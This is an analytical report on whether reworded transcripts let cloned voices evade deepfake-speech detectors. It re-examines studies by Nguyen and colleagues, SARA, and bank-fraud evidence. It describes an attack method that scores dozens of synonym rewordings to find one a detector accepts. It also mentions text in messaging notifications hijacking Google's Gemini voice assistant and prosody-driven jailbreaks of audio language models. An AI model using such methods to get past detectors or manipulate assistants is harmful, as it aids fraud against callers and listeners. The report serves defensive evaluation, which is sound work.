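Bank call centres come closest to being a documented setting for this attack. According to American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise*, companies that sell detectors have found AI-generated audio in calls meant to trick bank employees. These reports are incomplete, since a detection company can count only the fakes it catches.

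Official warnings are about cloned voices in general. Barr said that banks' identity checks often rely on voice detection, which may become vulnerable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024) summarises a 2024 deepfake alert from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. Banks had reported AI-made images on identity documents, and FinCEN added that live audio and video checks may be vulnerable too. In October 2026, the State Bank of India told customers to call back anyone who phones to ask for money, according to Mint's *Cyber fraud alert*.

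Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained in Fortune (2025) that some financial institutions still accept a voiceprint as proof of identity for moving large sums. A voiceprint check tests whose voice it is but, unlike an anti-spoofing detector, doesn't test whether the voice is human. A good clone might therefore fool a bank that relies on voiceprints alone, without any adversarial changes to its text.

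Crime statistics do not show how common voice cloning is. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Scams on businesses accounted for more than $30 million of those losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, but this figure combines AI-written emails with cloned voices. The FBI thinks its totals may be too low because many victims don't realise AI was involved. Czech police mostly do not say whether a caller used a cloned voice, and Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence zfalšuje hlas bankovního poradce k nerozeznání*, an article on fake bank calls, concludes that university demonstrations are better evidence of the threat than police cases.

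As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a fraudster changing a transcript to get past a detector. That is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because if police often cannot tell whether a voice was synthetic, they are unlikely to notice that someone chose its words to get past a detector.

One security analyst does expect fraudsters to manipulate timing, but for a different purpose. In ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do*, Alexander Leslie of the company Recorded Future suggests they might add pauses and disruptions so that a call seems to be cutting out. This would help fool the person on the line, whatever its effect on a detector.

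### Markup and style tags

So far the text has affected delivery indirectly, through the synthesiser's own predictions. Many services also let the text control delivery openly. The oldest widespread method is SSML, in which the writer puts tags around words or between them. Amazon's *Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML) Reference*, a guide for developers who build voice applications for Alexa, includes these:

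| Tag | What it controls |
|---|---|
| *prosody* | Pitch, volume and speaking rate |
| *break* | A pause of a chosen length, up to ten seconds |
| *emphasis* | Stress; stronger emphasis is louder and slower |
| *amazon:emotion* | An excited or disappointed delivery, at a chosen intensity |
| *amazon:domain* | A speaking style, such as that of a newsreader |

The *emphasis* tag makes Alexa use an older speech system, which may change the sound quality, so the tag is a poor way to test the effect of stress alone.

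Recent models accept looser instructions. Inworld calls its version audio markups, which are short pieces of text that request a speaking style or a non-verbal sound. Its engineers trained the model to follow them on pairs of neutral and stylised recordings of the same speaker. SSML has a published specification, but how well a style tag works depends on the model's training, and such instructions often failed in the experiments of Vigneaux and Cole and of Turetzky and colleagues.

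Services do some filtering. Alexa treats tags as instructions only if the developer has labelled the response as SSML, and it removes any tags it does not support. These rules do little against a hostile sender because the supported tags, including those for pitch and pauses, still work. A developer who copies a stranger's message into an SSML response is responsible for neutralising any tags in it first, for example by converting the angle brackets into ordinary characters. A service can also delete style tags that are on a known list before the text reaches the model.

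Punctuation is much harder to filter. Alexa pauses after a full stop and speaks a sentence that ends in a question mark as a question, as users want it to. Users of Cartesia's Sonic-3 request emphasis with ordinary quotation marks, so a filter that removed them would also damage ordinary messages. Filtering is therefore at best one defence among others, and it cannot stop a fraudster who runs the synthesiser.

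### A message that someone else's assistant reads aloud

Filtering matters most when the writer and the owner of the voice are different people. For example, a stranger might send a text message or publish a web page that someone's assistant reads aloud. The stranger controls the words and punctuation but not the synthesiser, the voice or the software that prepares the text. They usually cannot hear the result, though they might test the message on their own assistant. They aim to mislead the listener, and there may be no detector involved.

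Delivery can change what a sentence implies. *You don't have to pay today* suggests a later bill if the stress falls on *today*, and that someone else will pay if it falls on *you*. But a sender who can write anything could more easily and reliably write a plain lie, so altered delivery would help only if the written message had to look innocent, perhaps to a spam filter or a colleague, while the spoken version implied something different.

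This attack would work only under narrow conditions. The assistant would have to read the message word for word, since a summary would discard the sender's punctuation. The synthesiser would have to respond to the punctuation as the sender expected, and the listener would have to act without looking at the screen, as a driver might. Turetzky and colleagues found that the text before a sentence barely changed the stress within it, so the sender's control over stress is also weak.

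However, outsiders' text can reach a voice assistant. The security company SafeBreach disclosed in *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) that text in notifications from ordinary messaging apps could manipulate Google's Gemini voice assistant. Google had fixed the flaw by mid-November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. SafeBreach did not test prosody, and there appears to be no documented case of anyone altering an assistant's delivery to mislead its user.

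The listener may also be a machine. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) found that delivery can affect how models respond to spoken input, even when the words stay the same.

### Accidents

Most odd text comes from people who have never thought about detectors and only want to be understood. They leave out commas, misspell words and write dates in unusual ways, and they often never hear the audio. Their text does harm if a listener relies on a misread sentence, or if the accidental wording causes a detector to give the wrong result.

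Misreadings are common in deployed products. Amazon's guide explains that a developer may want Alexa to read a string of digits as a telephone number, and SSML has a tag for this. But the text isn't always the cause of strange output. Inworld notes that models that generate speech token by token sometimes produce clicks, pops or unnatural vocal sounds spontaneously.

Accidental changes in wording can also affect detectors. Before they searched for effective edits, Nguyen and colleagues replaced one random word with a synonym in each of 1,439 transcripts. AASIST-2, an open-source detector, misclassified up to 5.7% of the resulting clips (about 82). The figure covers only one detector, and some of the clips might also have been misclassified on another run with the original wording.

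Even so, a fraudster who makes many calls could benefit from such luck without knowing anything about detectors. If each call had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, at least one of twenty calls would get through about 69% of the time ($1-0.943^{20}\approx 0.69$). Calls in the same cloned voice are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different. But the calculation illustrates Barr's general point about fraud, that criminals can try many targets cheaply and need only a few successes.

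The effect can also hurt honest callers by accident. Nguyen and colleagues point out that non-native speakers may stutter or choose unexpected words, which could make a detector less likely to accept their real voices as human, though the researchers did not test this. A bank customer rejected this way would probably never learn that their wording was the reason.

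## Tests of detectors on reworded speech

In a preliminary test, random synonyms misled AASIST-2 in up to 5.7% of cases. In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues searched for versions of each sentence that a detector would classify as human. They used 1,439 English transcripts from VoiceWukong, a dataset for testing synthetic speech detectors. A program replaced words with near-synonyms, using automatic checks to keep the meaning and grammar much the same. The voice and the synthesiser did not change.

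The researchers attacked three open-source detectors, AASIST-2, CLAD and RawNet-2, using nine synthetic voices. Four were stock voices from Kokoro, a small, fast open system. Four more were clones of celebrities made with Coqui, an open voice-cloning system, and the last was a male voice from F5-TTS. For each of the 27 pairs of detector and voice, they ran the attack with four ways of proposing replacements and averaged the results.

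All of these edits are wording changes, so a changed verdict does not show whether prosody was the cause.

### Open-source detectors

The average attack success rate ranged from 0% for some pairs to 91.6% for one. The table gives the spread for each detector.

| Detector | Fakes caught before the edits | Lowest success rate | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST-2 | 85.5% to 98.9% | 20.1% | 62.2% | 82.0% |
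| CLAD | 83.3% to 99.7% | 0.0% | 54.7% | 91.6% |
| RawNet-2 | 83.2% to 100.0% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 75.6% |

The median acceptance rate for reworded clips was 38.4% over all 27 pairs of detector and voice, and nine pairs were above 60%. The same detector could reject almost every reworded clip in one voice and accept most of them in another from the same synthesiser. CLAD accepted 0.0% of the reworded clips in the cloned voice of Oprah Winfrey, but 79.0% of those in the cloned voice of Taylor Swift that it had caught before rewording. RawNet-2 accepted 75.6% of the reworded clips in one American female voice from Kokoro, although it looks like the most robust of the three detectors. Because the rates vary this much, a bank could not estimate its own risk from an average over such pairs.

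Nguyen and colleagues report that female voices evaded the detectors more easily than male ones, but there were exceptions. With CLAD, Kokoro's British male voice had a higher success rate than the British female one (54.7% against 36.2%), and the Winfrey clone was among the most resistant voices for all three detectors. Four female and five male voices are too few to establish a general difference between male and female voices.

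One of the averages is also misleading. The 56.6% average attack success rate against CLAD for Kokoro's American male voice includes a run in which the detector caught 34% of the fakes before the attack and none after it. In the other three runs, it caught 99.8% before the attack, and the attack's success rate was between 35.4% and 50.1%. Without the outlier, the average is 42.2%.

### Commercial detectors

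Nguyen and colleagues also tested two commercial detectors, which they call API-A and API-B, and added a commercial synthesiser from OpenAI. For each pairing of detector and synthesiser, they used 100 transcripts, one voice, and only the method of proposing replacements that had worked best in earlier tests.

| Synthesiser | API-A: fakes caught before and after | API-B: fakes caught before and after |
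|---|---|---|
| Coqui | 100% and 98% | 100% and 100% |
| F5-TTS | 99% and 70% | 100% and 100% |
| Kokoro | 100% and 74% | 100% and 100% |
| OpenAI | 95% and 32% | 100% and 96% |

The paper's abstract gives API-A's largest drop as 100% to 32%, but the starting point in its results table is 95%. The attack success rate in that case was 66.3%, or 63 of the 95 fakes that API-A had initially caught.

In a sample of 100 clips, a detector that catches 32 could have a true detection rate of about 24% to 42%, and one that catches all 100 could still miss up to 4% in the long run. The gap between API-A and API-B is much too large to be chance, but the differences between API-A's results for F5-TTS and Kokoro could easily be due to chance.

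For each synthesiser, the researchers chose the voice whose fakes the detector had caught most often, reasoning that this would give a lower bound on the attack's effect. Their open-source results cast doubt on that, because small edits may have a large effect even on a voice whose fakes are easy to detect. Before the edits, AASIST-2 caught more of the Taylor Swift clips than of the Donald Trump clips (94.4% against 85.5%), but after them it lost more of the Swift clips (82.0% against 69.9%).

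### The worst of many versions

A single random synonym changed the verdict on at most 5.7% of clips, while the full attack had a median success rate of 62.2% against the same detector. The full attack did better mainly because the program synthesised and scored about 60 clips for each sentence and needed only one that the detector would accept.

Suppose that a detector misses 1 in 100 versions of a sentence, chosen at random, and that the misses are independent. The chance that at least one of 60 versions gets through is

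$$1-0.99^{60}\approx 0.45.$$

A detector that is right on 99% of versions could still fail on nearly half of the sentences if an attacker can keep rewording them. With a 5.7% miss rate, the same formula gives a failure rate of 97%.

The attack did worse than 97% against AASIST-2, even though its choice of words was not random. This suggests that the versions of one sentence tend to pass or fail together, with some sentences having many versions that the detector accepts and others having none. (The comparison is rough, since 5.7% was the highest figure in the preliminary test and the checks on meaning ruled out many replacements.)

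A company that screens calls from fraudsters who aren't trying to evade detectors should care about average performance, which the random-synonym test comes closer to measuring. The attack success rate is relevant to the worst case, an attacker who can score dozens of versions before choosing one. This rate also depends on the quality of the search. For AASIST-2 and one Kokoro voice, it ranged from 35.2% to 81.0% across the four ways of proposing replacements. A better search might raise it further, so a low rate shows only that this search usually failed.

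The experiment also lacks a control for synthesisers whose output varies from run to run. Nguyen and colleagues do not report testing sixty clips of the *unchanged* sentence, which might include one that the detector accepts.

A high similarity score does not guarantee that a reworded transcript keeps its original meaning. The reworded transcripts scored about 90 out of 100 on average for similarity to the originals in the open-source tests, and between 80.8 and 89.3 in the tests of commercial detectors. But in the simulated phone call with the fake Brad Pitt, one accepted replacement changed a medical fact. A stricter check would have rejected some edits and lowered the success rates, though nobody has measured by how much.

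### Detectors tuned to the synthesiser

Before attacking the open-source detectors, Nguyen and colleagues adjusted each one to the synthesiser it would be tested on. The detectors are neural networks that store the typical average and spread of their internal features and use these values to put new inputs on a common scale. The researchers recalculated the values from a small set of clips not used in the test, aiming to detect more than 90% of the synthesiser's fakes. Four of the 27 detector-synthesiser pairs ended up below that target.

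Detectors often fail on synthesisers that were not in their training data, which King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, calls a fundamental problem for the field. For its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, Podonos, a company that evaluates voice software, tested four open-source detectors on newer voices. The four, which included RawNet2 and AASIST (the predecessor of AASIST-2), had been trained on ASVspoof 2019, a research collection of older synthetic speech. They scored between 48% and 63% on a test set that was half real and half fake, where guessing would score 50%.

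An attack success rate would mean little for a detector that already missed half the fakes. But the adjustment also means that the results describe detectors prepared for a known synthesiser. A bank does not know which synthesiser a fraudster will use, and if its detector has not been prepared for that one, the fraudster may not need to reword anything.

The adjustment may also have made AASIST-2 reject more real speech. In a separate calculation, Nguyen and colleagues compared its scores for real speech with its scores for Kokoro's fakes and found an EER of 0.327 before any attack, or about one error in every three clips. In the main experiment, however, it detected more than 90% of Kokoro's fakes. A threshold that misses fewer than 10% of fakes must reject at least 32.7% of real speech, because lowering one error rate below the EER raises the other above it. If both results come from the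 same adjusted detector, it labelled at least about a third of real clips as fake, whereas on a general test AASIST-2 had correctly classified 90.9% of them.

After the attack the EER rose to 0.429, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers asked whether a defender could cope by moving the threshold, which would not work for this detector. More than half of the reworded fakes scored above the old threshold, and even the best new one would misclassify about 43% of both the real and the fake speech. This result is a weak basis for a general conclusion because the detector was already poor before the attack raised its EER by ten points. Nobody has done the same calculation for a detector that started with a low EER, such as 2%.

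All the transcripts were in English. Nguyen and colleagues note that the results might differ for languages with different grammar and word structure.

### The price of being steady

API-B barely reacted to the rewording. On a set of real and fake clips from VoiceWukong, it correctly identified 95.3% of the fake clips but only 28.1% of the real ones. Nguyen and colleagues say its resistance to the rewording is partly due to this bias towards labelling speech as fake.

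Consider a call centre that receives 10,000 calls, of which 1% are fake. That makes 100 fake calls and 9,900 real ones. API-B would recognise 28.1% of the real callers and flag the remaining 71.9%:

$$9{,}900 \times 0.719 \approx 7{,}100 \text{ false alarms.}$$

It would also catch about 95 of the 100 fakes. Of the roughly 7,200 calls it flagged, only 1 in 76 would be fake, and staff would soon ignore it.

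Some other detectors have much lower false-alarm rates. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) tested a detector from Resemble AI, where most of them work, and it flagged about 3% of real speech as fake. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 edition of the Podonos leaderboard, which by then covered 28 systems. The commercial systems flagged between 0.1% and 53.7% of real speech as fake, and the lowest rate was for the company that published the report. The next table applies these rates to the same 10,000 calls.

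| Detector | Real speech flagged as fake | False alarms among 9,900 real calls | Fakes caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-B | 71.9% | about 7,100 | 95 |
| Highest rate among Podonos' commercial systems | 53.7% | about 5,300 | 96 |
| API-A | 37.0% | about 3,700 | 78 |
| AASIST-2, on the VoiceWukong clips | 9.1% | about 900 | 85 |
| Resemble AI's detector, in its own test | about 3% | about 300 | more than 99 |
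| Lowest rate among Podonos' commercial systems | 0.1% | about 10 | 100 |

The rows come from three different sets of recordings, so the table is not a ranking. A detector could also do worse on a real phone line than on clean clips.

King warns that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake, and the calculation shows why the exact share matters so much when fakes are rare. The calculation also shows a weakness of the attack success rate, which ignores real speech. LCNN, one of the open-source systems that Podonos tested, labels every clip as fake. Its attack success rate would be 0% because no rewording could get past it, yet it would be useless as a detector. API-B has the same problem to a lesser degree. Any claim that a detector resists rewording should therefore include the detector's false-alarm rate.

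### Models that explain their verdicts

Two members of the same team later tried the attack on a different type of detector. In *SARA*, Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026) tested five audio language models, which take a recording as input and write text about it. They trained each model to comment on a clip's prosody, disfluency (hesitations and filler words), speed, speaking style, liveliness (breathing and other signs of a living speaker) and audio quality, and then to classify the clip as real or fake. The training clips came from ASVspoof 2019, and another AI model wrote the example comments.

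The models were tested against two kinds of attack. One used the earlier study's rewording program with four Kokoro voices. The other altered finished audio by adding background noise, stretching or shifting it in time, or changing its volume and adding echo. On average, rewording succeeded 61.73% of the time, compared with 47.38% for altering the audio.

Nguyen, Fleming and Le then retrained four of the models on comments written by a different AI model, and the result changed completely.

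| Model | Rewording | Altered audio | Rewording, after retraining | Altered audio, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 90.0% | 46.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2-Audio | 31.5% | 45.7% | 3.9% | 42.6% |
| Granite-speech | 51.8% | 49.7% | 16.3% | 48.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 52.6% | 46.1% | 11.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-3n | 82.8% | 49.1% | 93.1% | 85.7% |

With the second set of comments, three of the four models resisted rewording far better than altered audio. Across the four, rewording succeeded 31.3% of the time and altered audio 57.5%. The paper presents this test as a check that its findings carry over to other training data. The results support a narrower finding about the explanations but contradict the paper's main claim that rewording is the stronger attack.

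The main comparison gave rewording an advantage, because the rewording program searched for versions that would fool the model, whereas the researchers drew the noise levels and other audio settings at random from fixed ranges. An attacker who tuned the noise as carefully might do better than 47.38%.

Low accuracy before the attack is another problem. Nguyen, Fleming and Le also trained versions of the models that give a verdict without comments. Two of these, Audio-Flamingo-3 and Granite-speech, caught only about 36% of the Kokoro fakes before rewording. For one American female voice, Audio-Flamingo-3 caught none, yet the results list an attack success rate of 100%. That figure is meaningless because the success rate is a share of the fakes caught at first, and there weren't any. The average of 71.75% for the models without comments still includes it.

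The versions with comments usually started from higher accuracy. Granite-speech was an exception in the American male voice, where it caught 40.5% of the fakes and rewording then made it miss 97.0% of those. In the other three voices, rewording made it miss between 34.7% and 40.7% of the fakes it had caught, so much of its 51.8% average comes from the one voice where it started with low accuracy. Rewording succeeded 71.75% of the time without comments and 61.73% with them, but this difference could be chance ($p=0.27$), so there is no good evidence that asking a model to explain itself protects it from rewording.

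### What the explanations revealed

Model explanations are useful partly because people can check them, so Nguyen, Fleming and Le measured coherence, the share of comments that support the model's own verdict. For example, a comment that a voice has an unnaturally flat pitch is incoherent if the model then classifies the voice as real. A second language model judged coherence, and it scored 95.19% on a measure of agreement with the researchers' hand labels for 100 explanations.

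Altered audio lowered coherence in all five models, by 14.20 points on average. Rewording lowered it by only 3.91 points, which could be chance. The paper concludes that a model fooled by rewording still gives an explanation that fits its wrong verdict. The clearest example is Gemma-3n, which was wrong about every reworded fake that it had previously caught in the American female voice, while 95.3% of its comments supported its verdicts.

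The average change is small, however, because large changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Under rewording, coherence fell by 18.4 points in Granite-speech and 20.5 points in Phi-4-multimodal but rose by 22.9 points in Gemma-3n. After the retraining, it changed by less than eight points in all four models, which fits the paper's conclusion better. Whether the explanation shows signs of the rewording seems to depend on the model and its training.

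The comments do not reliably describe the sound, so a comment that a clip has flat intonation is poor evidence that it does. The researchers asked the models questions about 2,621 recordings with known properties. The best model, Qwen2-Audio, answered 49.40% correctly. On questions about prosody, such as intonation, stress and emotion, the five trained models averaged about 39%.

### Prosody in the SARA experiments

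Nguyen, Fleming and Le also looked for links between how well a model perceives prosody and how it behaves under attack. They measured dissonance, the share of explanations that contradict the verdict when the verdict is wrong. High dissonance would be useful because the explanations would often point to the truth when the verdict did not.

Models that answered more of the prosody questions correctly showed a larger rise in dissonance under rewording ($r=0.602$, where 1 would be a perfect positive relationship), but the correlation was negative under altered audio ($r=-0.566$). The paper treats both correlations as statistically significant, but the calculation seems to count each model once for every voice or type of alteration, which gives 20 data points for rewording and 15 for altered audio. These points are far from independent, because there were only five models, each with one prosody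 score. The table also has 36 correlations, and one or two of those would look significant by chance.

The correlation between a model's ability to recognize prosody and attack success is more relevant to whether prosody matters. It was close to zero for rewording ($r=-0.142$, $p=0.551$), so models that were better at recognizing prosody were not clearly harder or easier to fool. None of these figures measures the prosody of the clips themselves.

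An appendix to the paper claims that a reworded transcript yields audio with "complex prosody" and illustrates this with a single sentence. It includes no measurements of pitch, pauses or duration, so this is a guess about the cause rather than a finding.

The explanations might still help to catch an attack. The researchers trained a separate classifier to detect attacked clips from the model's confidence, the coherence of its comments and its scores on the perception questions, without the audio. The classifier's best F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 77.59% over both kinds of attack. It did better on rewording alone (87.10%) than on altered audio alone (76.97%), even though rewording had disturbed the average coherence less.

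When a model's comments on prosody stopped supporting its verdict, the estimated probability of an attack rose by 6.07 percentage points, making this one of the stronger warning signs. The models perceive prosody badly, so this does not mean that the attack had changed the prosody in any particular way.

The classifier transferred poorly to the models that had learned from the second set of comments, and its F1 score on their explanations fell to 53.65%. If half of the clips were attacked, flagging every clip would give an F1 score of 66.7%. Nguyen, Fleming and Le suggest training the classifier on the output of the model it will monitor. This might work, but a defender would have to repeat the training after every update to that model.

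### Looking for independent confirmation

Neither study appears to have been independently replicated as of December 2026. *SARA* uses the same rewording program as the 2025 experiment and shares two of its researchers, so it extends the earlier work but does not independently confirm it. Separate research supports one suspected cause. In *Linguistic Bias Mitigation for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) found that real and fake clips in the ASVspoof 5 training data differ in what is said, which detectors can exploit. However, Nguyen and colleagues found in 2025 that retraining on matched sentences did not remove the weakness.

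A test of Resemble AI's detector by Müller and colleagues comes closest to a contrary result. They wrote 640 sentences, half of them ordinary business messages and half fraudulent ones, such as urgent demands for payment. Eight people from a larger group spanning 30 US states recorded each sentence, and eight open-source voice-cloning systems, including F5-TTS, produced an equal number of fakes, for a total of 10,240 clips. The detector caught 99.6% of the fakes of ordinary messages and 99.5% of the fakes of fraudulent ones. It correctly identified 96.9% and 97.1% of the real recordings, respectively. Müller and colleagues conclude with 99% confidence that accuracy on the two kinds of message differs by no more than two percentage points, and that the detector does not respond to what a speaker says.

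The first conclusion is well supported, at least for these sentences and synthesisers. The second is too strong. The test compared averages over two groups of sentences, and a detector can have the same average for both while failing on some rewording of nearly any sentence. If a detector misses 0.5% of versions at random, trying 60 independent versions of each sentence would produce at least one miss for about 26% of sentences. The real figure for this detector is unknown and might be much lower or higher, because Müller and colleagues did not generate several versions of the same sentence and look for the worst one.

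By October 2026, 13 of the 28 detectors on the Podonos leaderboard were more than 95% accurate on ordinary synthetic clips, which makes API-A and API-B look outdated. There appear to be no published results for any of those 13 on transcripts reworded to fool them.

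## Whether prosody explains the detectors' errors

The attacks by Nguyen and colleagues changed the words and the prosody together, so the verdicts alone do not show what misled the detectors. There are at least three possible explanations.

One explanation is that the synthesiser reads the new sentence with different prosody (pauses, stress or intonation), and the detector accepts the clip as real because this delivery is closer to the real speech in its training data.

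Another is linguistic bias. The detector may have learned to treat some wording as a sign of a real speaker, whatever the delivery.

The last possible explanation is that the detector learned from a limited set of clips that covers the synthesiser's voice poorly. The voice can produce many combinations of sounds that those clips did not contain, and a reworded sentence may include one that the detector fails to flag. In that case, nothing about the new words or their delivery is special, and an attacker succeeds by trying enough rewordings.

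More than one explanation may be true, and the mix may differ between detectors. But they predict different results in some experiments.

| Test | Changed prosody | Linguistic bias | Poor coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, different prosody | Score changes | Score stays the same | Score may move either way |
| Different words, same prosody | Score stays the same | Score changes | Score may move either way |
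| A person reads both wordings aloud | Score changes only if the delivery does | Score changes | Little change |
| Retrain the detector on matched sentences | Weakness remains | Weakness mostly disappears | Weakness remains |

Nguyen and colleagues ran a version of the retraining test, and other groups have run experiments similar to the test with fixed words. The other two tests appear to have no published results.

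### What the regression measured

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the cause statistically. They fitted a logistic regression to the reworded clips from their attacks on the three open-source detectors. The model used 14 measurements, each describing the transcript, the audio or the detector, to estimate the probability that the detector accepted a clip as real.

The coefficients of such a model are in log-odds. If a detector accepts 20 clips out of 100, the odds of acceptance are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 0.25. With $p$ for the probability of acceptance and $x_1,\dots,x_{14}$ for the measurements, the model is

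$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_{14}x_{14}.$$

Raising $x_k$ by one unit adds $\beta_k$ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_k}$, the odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no association. The table gives the odds ratios for six of the coefficients and shows how one extra unit would change the chance of acceptance for a clip that started at 20%.

| Measurement | Coefficient | Odds ratio | A 20% chance becomes |
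|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram distance between the old and new clips | 0.2063 | 1.23 | 23.5% |
| Change in how unpredictable the text is | 0.0758 | 1.08 | 21.2% |
| Change in the clip's duration | 0.0748 | 1.08 | 21.2% |
| Change in "production quality" | 0.0307 | 1.03 | 20.5% |
| Share of words replaced | -0.3507 | 0.70 | 15.0% |
| Similarity of the voice's clips inside the detector | -0.9013 | 0.41 | 9.2% |

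These numbers are comparable only if Nguyen and colleagues standardised the measurements, rescaling each one so that a unit is one standard deviation. They do not say whether they did, but the standard errors suggest so, since these are between 0.007 and 0.009 for measurements as different as duration, spectrogram distance and the share of words replaced. With raw units, the standard errors would probably differ by a factor of ten or more.

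The odds ratios are most likely per standard deviation, and the size of their standard errors also fits this reading. For a standardised measurement that is uncorrelated with the others, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $n$ is the number of clips and $p$ is the share the detectors accepted. The 108 attack runs on 1,439 sentences could supply at most about 155,000 clips, and the detectors accepted roughly 44% of them, which gives a standard error of about 0.005. Correlations between the measurements would raise it.

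The standard errors are still too small because the clips are not independent. The same sentences recur in every run, and the similarity measurement has only 27 values, one for each pair of detector and voice, but the regression treats it as if it were measured separately for every clip.

### How little of it concerns prosody

None of the 14 measurements isolates pitch, stress or pausing. The paper's appendix labels one score "prosody quality", but the main text calls it production quality, one of four ratings from Audiobox Aesthetics, Meta's program for judging audio. The appendix label is probably a mistake, since the appendix names for the other three ratings don't match the main text either. The score was only weakly associated with acceptance ($p=0.069$).

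Spectrogram distance has the largest coefficient of any acoustic measurement, but it reflects the sounds of the new words at least as much as their prosody. Nguyen and colleagues calculated it with dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes two spectrograms to align them, then adds the remaining differences. This hides much of any difference in timing but not differences in vowels or consonants. Clips that sound more different from the original pass more often, which is consistent with all three explanations.

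The change in duration is closer to prosody. Reworded clips that were longer than the originals evaded the detectors slightly more often, but a longer synonym, a slower delivery or an extra pause would each lengthen a clip. The direction is also odd, because Nguyen and colleagues measured duration on the grounds that *shorter* speech is harder to detect.

Other associations may come from the attack itself. Clips with more replaced words were less likely to pass, and the paper concludes that heavier rewording makes a clip look more fake. But if the attack stops once it succeeds, the sentences that are hardest to get past the detector will end up with the most replacements. Because a program chose the clips for their scores, a regression on them cannot easily separate the effect of an edit from the way the program chose it.

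The strongest evidence for poor coverage is a measurement the paper calls audio encoder similarity. A neural detector converts each clip into a long list of numbers before classifying it. The researchers averaged these lists over all the original clips in one voice, then calculated how close each clip's list was to the average. A voice whose clips were more similar by one standard deviation had 0.41 times the odds of acceptance. Oprah Winfrey's cloned voice, for which rewording almost never fooled CLAD, had a nearly perfect similarity score.

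This result explains less than it seems to. If a detector represents everything a voice says in nearly the same way, rewording can hardly change the verdict. That leaves open why the clips of other voices are more spread out. The detector could be responding to differences in their pauses or in their wording.

The two largest coefficients are for the detector's ordinary accuracy on fake speech (3.1254) and on real speech (-2.5911). Nguyen and colleagues infer that a detector's initial bias leads directly to vulnerability, but they had only three detectors, so each accuracy score has only three values. Almost any two numbers per detector would fit the data equally well, including its year of publication and the number of letters in its name. The scores serve only as labels for the three detectors. (They do have one useful side effect. With the detectors' overall differences accounted for,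 the similarity result comes from comparing voices within each detector.)

### Different sentences in the real and fake clips

Linguistic bias requires an imbalance between the transcripts of real and fake training clips, and Nguyen and colleagues found one in ASVspoof 2019, which most open-source detectors learn from. On average, the fakes had 1.59 more tokens (words or pieces of words) and 6.26 more phonemes, and their perplexity was 27.43 points higher. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so unusual wording raises it.

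The difference in length is better supported than the difference in perplexity. A separate table in the paper splits the clips by the speaker's gender, and the fakes are longer in both groups (7.85 tokens against 7.08 for men, and 9.09 against 6.92 for women). For perplexity, the table shows a small gap for men and a gap in the opposite direction for women. All four perplexity averages in this table are close to 100, but another table gives overall averages of 160.65 for fakes and 133.23 for real clips. Combining groups that average about 100 cannot give an average of 160, so either the tables use different calculations or one of them is wrong.

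Even if the difference in perplexity is real, a detector that learned to associate long, unpredictable sentences with fakes should be more likely to reject a sentence after an edit makes it longer or less predictable. In the regression, such edits went with more acceptances. Nguyen and colleagues cite this association as a sign that the imbalance in the training data caused the weakness, but a simple version of that theory predicts the opposite. Linguistic bias could still affect the detectors through particular words or topics that these averages miss.

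The imbalance in ASVspoof 5, a newer collection, is in which sentences people and machines read. Dao and colleagues used a language model called SONAR to group its training clips by meaning into 32 clusters. Most clusters contained only fakes, and the real clips were concentrated in the rest. A second model, which they trained to recognise individual phrases, gave similar results. When they plotted the clips of one randomly chosen speaker, the fakes formed groups of eight, which they attribute to the eight synthesisers behind the data, and the real clips lay far from them.

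A detector could learn a lot from such a pattern without learning anything about synthetic sound. The cluster analysis shows that this shortcut exists but doesn't show that detectors use it. Dao and colleagues' other experiment provides stronger evidence that they do, because a detector trained to ignore wording made fewer errors on nine other collections of English speech.

Data that could test for linguistic bias in real speech may already exist. Müller and colleagues had eight people record each of 640 sentences, and Resemble AI's detector wrongly flagged about 150 of the 5,120 recordings. Errors caused by wording would cluster on particular sentences, while errors caused by a reader's voice or microphone would cluster on particular people. Müller and colleagues report only averages over large groups, such as men and women or ordinary and fraudulent messages, which cannot show either pattern.

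### Retraining on matched sentences

To test the effect of linguistic bias, Nguyen and colleagues removed the imbalance from ASVspoof 2019 by keeping only clips whose transcripts appeared in both the real and the fake speech. This cut the training set from 25,000 clips to 4,400. They trained AASIST-2 and RawNet-2 from scratch on these clips, then repeated the attacks on the retrained detectors using Kokoro's British male voice. The table compares the results with those for the original detectors on the same voice.

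| Detector | Original: average success rate | Original: range over four ways of proposing words | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST-2 | 58.1% | 34.8% to 77.0% | 36.08% |
| RawNet-2 | 1.1% | 0.1% to 3.2% | 47.15% |

AASIST-2 appears to have become more robust, but there may have been no improvement, because 36.08% is within the original range and the paper does not say how the second attack proposed words. RawNet-2 became much weaker, and no method of proposing words could account for the rise from about 1% to 47%.

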